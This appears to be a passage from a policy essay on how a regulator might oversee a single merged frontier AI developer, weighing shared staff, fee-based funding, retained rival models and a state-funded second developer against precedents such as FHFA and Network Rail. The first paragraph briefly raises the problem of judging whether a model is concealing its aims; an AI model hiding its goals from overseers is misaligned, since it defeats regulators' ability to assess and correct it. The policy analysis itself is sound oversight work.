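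France benefited at ITER from placing the regulator inside a larger body with other work. An AI regulator could similarly share staff with agencies that deal with computer security, biological hazards and data centres. Their knowledge would help it assess the harm a model could do and protect the model from theft. It would be less help in judging whether a model was concealing its aims, because few people outside the developer would have studied anything comparable, a difficulty ASNR also had with fusion.

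Protected funding has a mixed record. Fees freed FHFA from the annual budget votes that Fannie Mae had used against OFHEO, but they also let FHFA's leadership cut the inspector general's budget. An AI regulator would need several years' funding at a time, with separate money for its second team and for whoever investigates the regulator. Fees from the only developer could pay for all of this, as long as neither the developer nor the head of the agency could set the amounts.

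Keeping rivals' old models for comparison costs little but is largely untested. The models would give the regulator tools that the developer did not build and preserve a record of what other methods had achieved. But they would soon be outdated, and the developer could then beat all of them and still be doing badly, just as Network Rail could improve on its own past performance and still be doing badly.

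A government could instead pay a second developer to stay close to the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so this would be by far the most expensive safeguard. It would also undermine a main reason for a merger, which is to end the race. But the competitor's engineers could challenge the leader's claims, and customers could switch to the competitor if the regulator had to shut down the leader's model.
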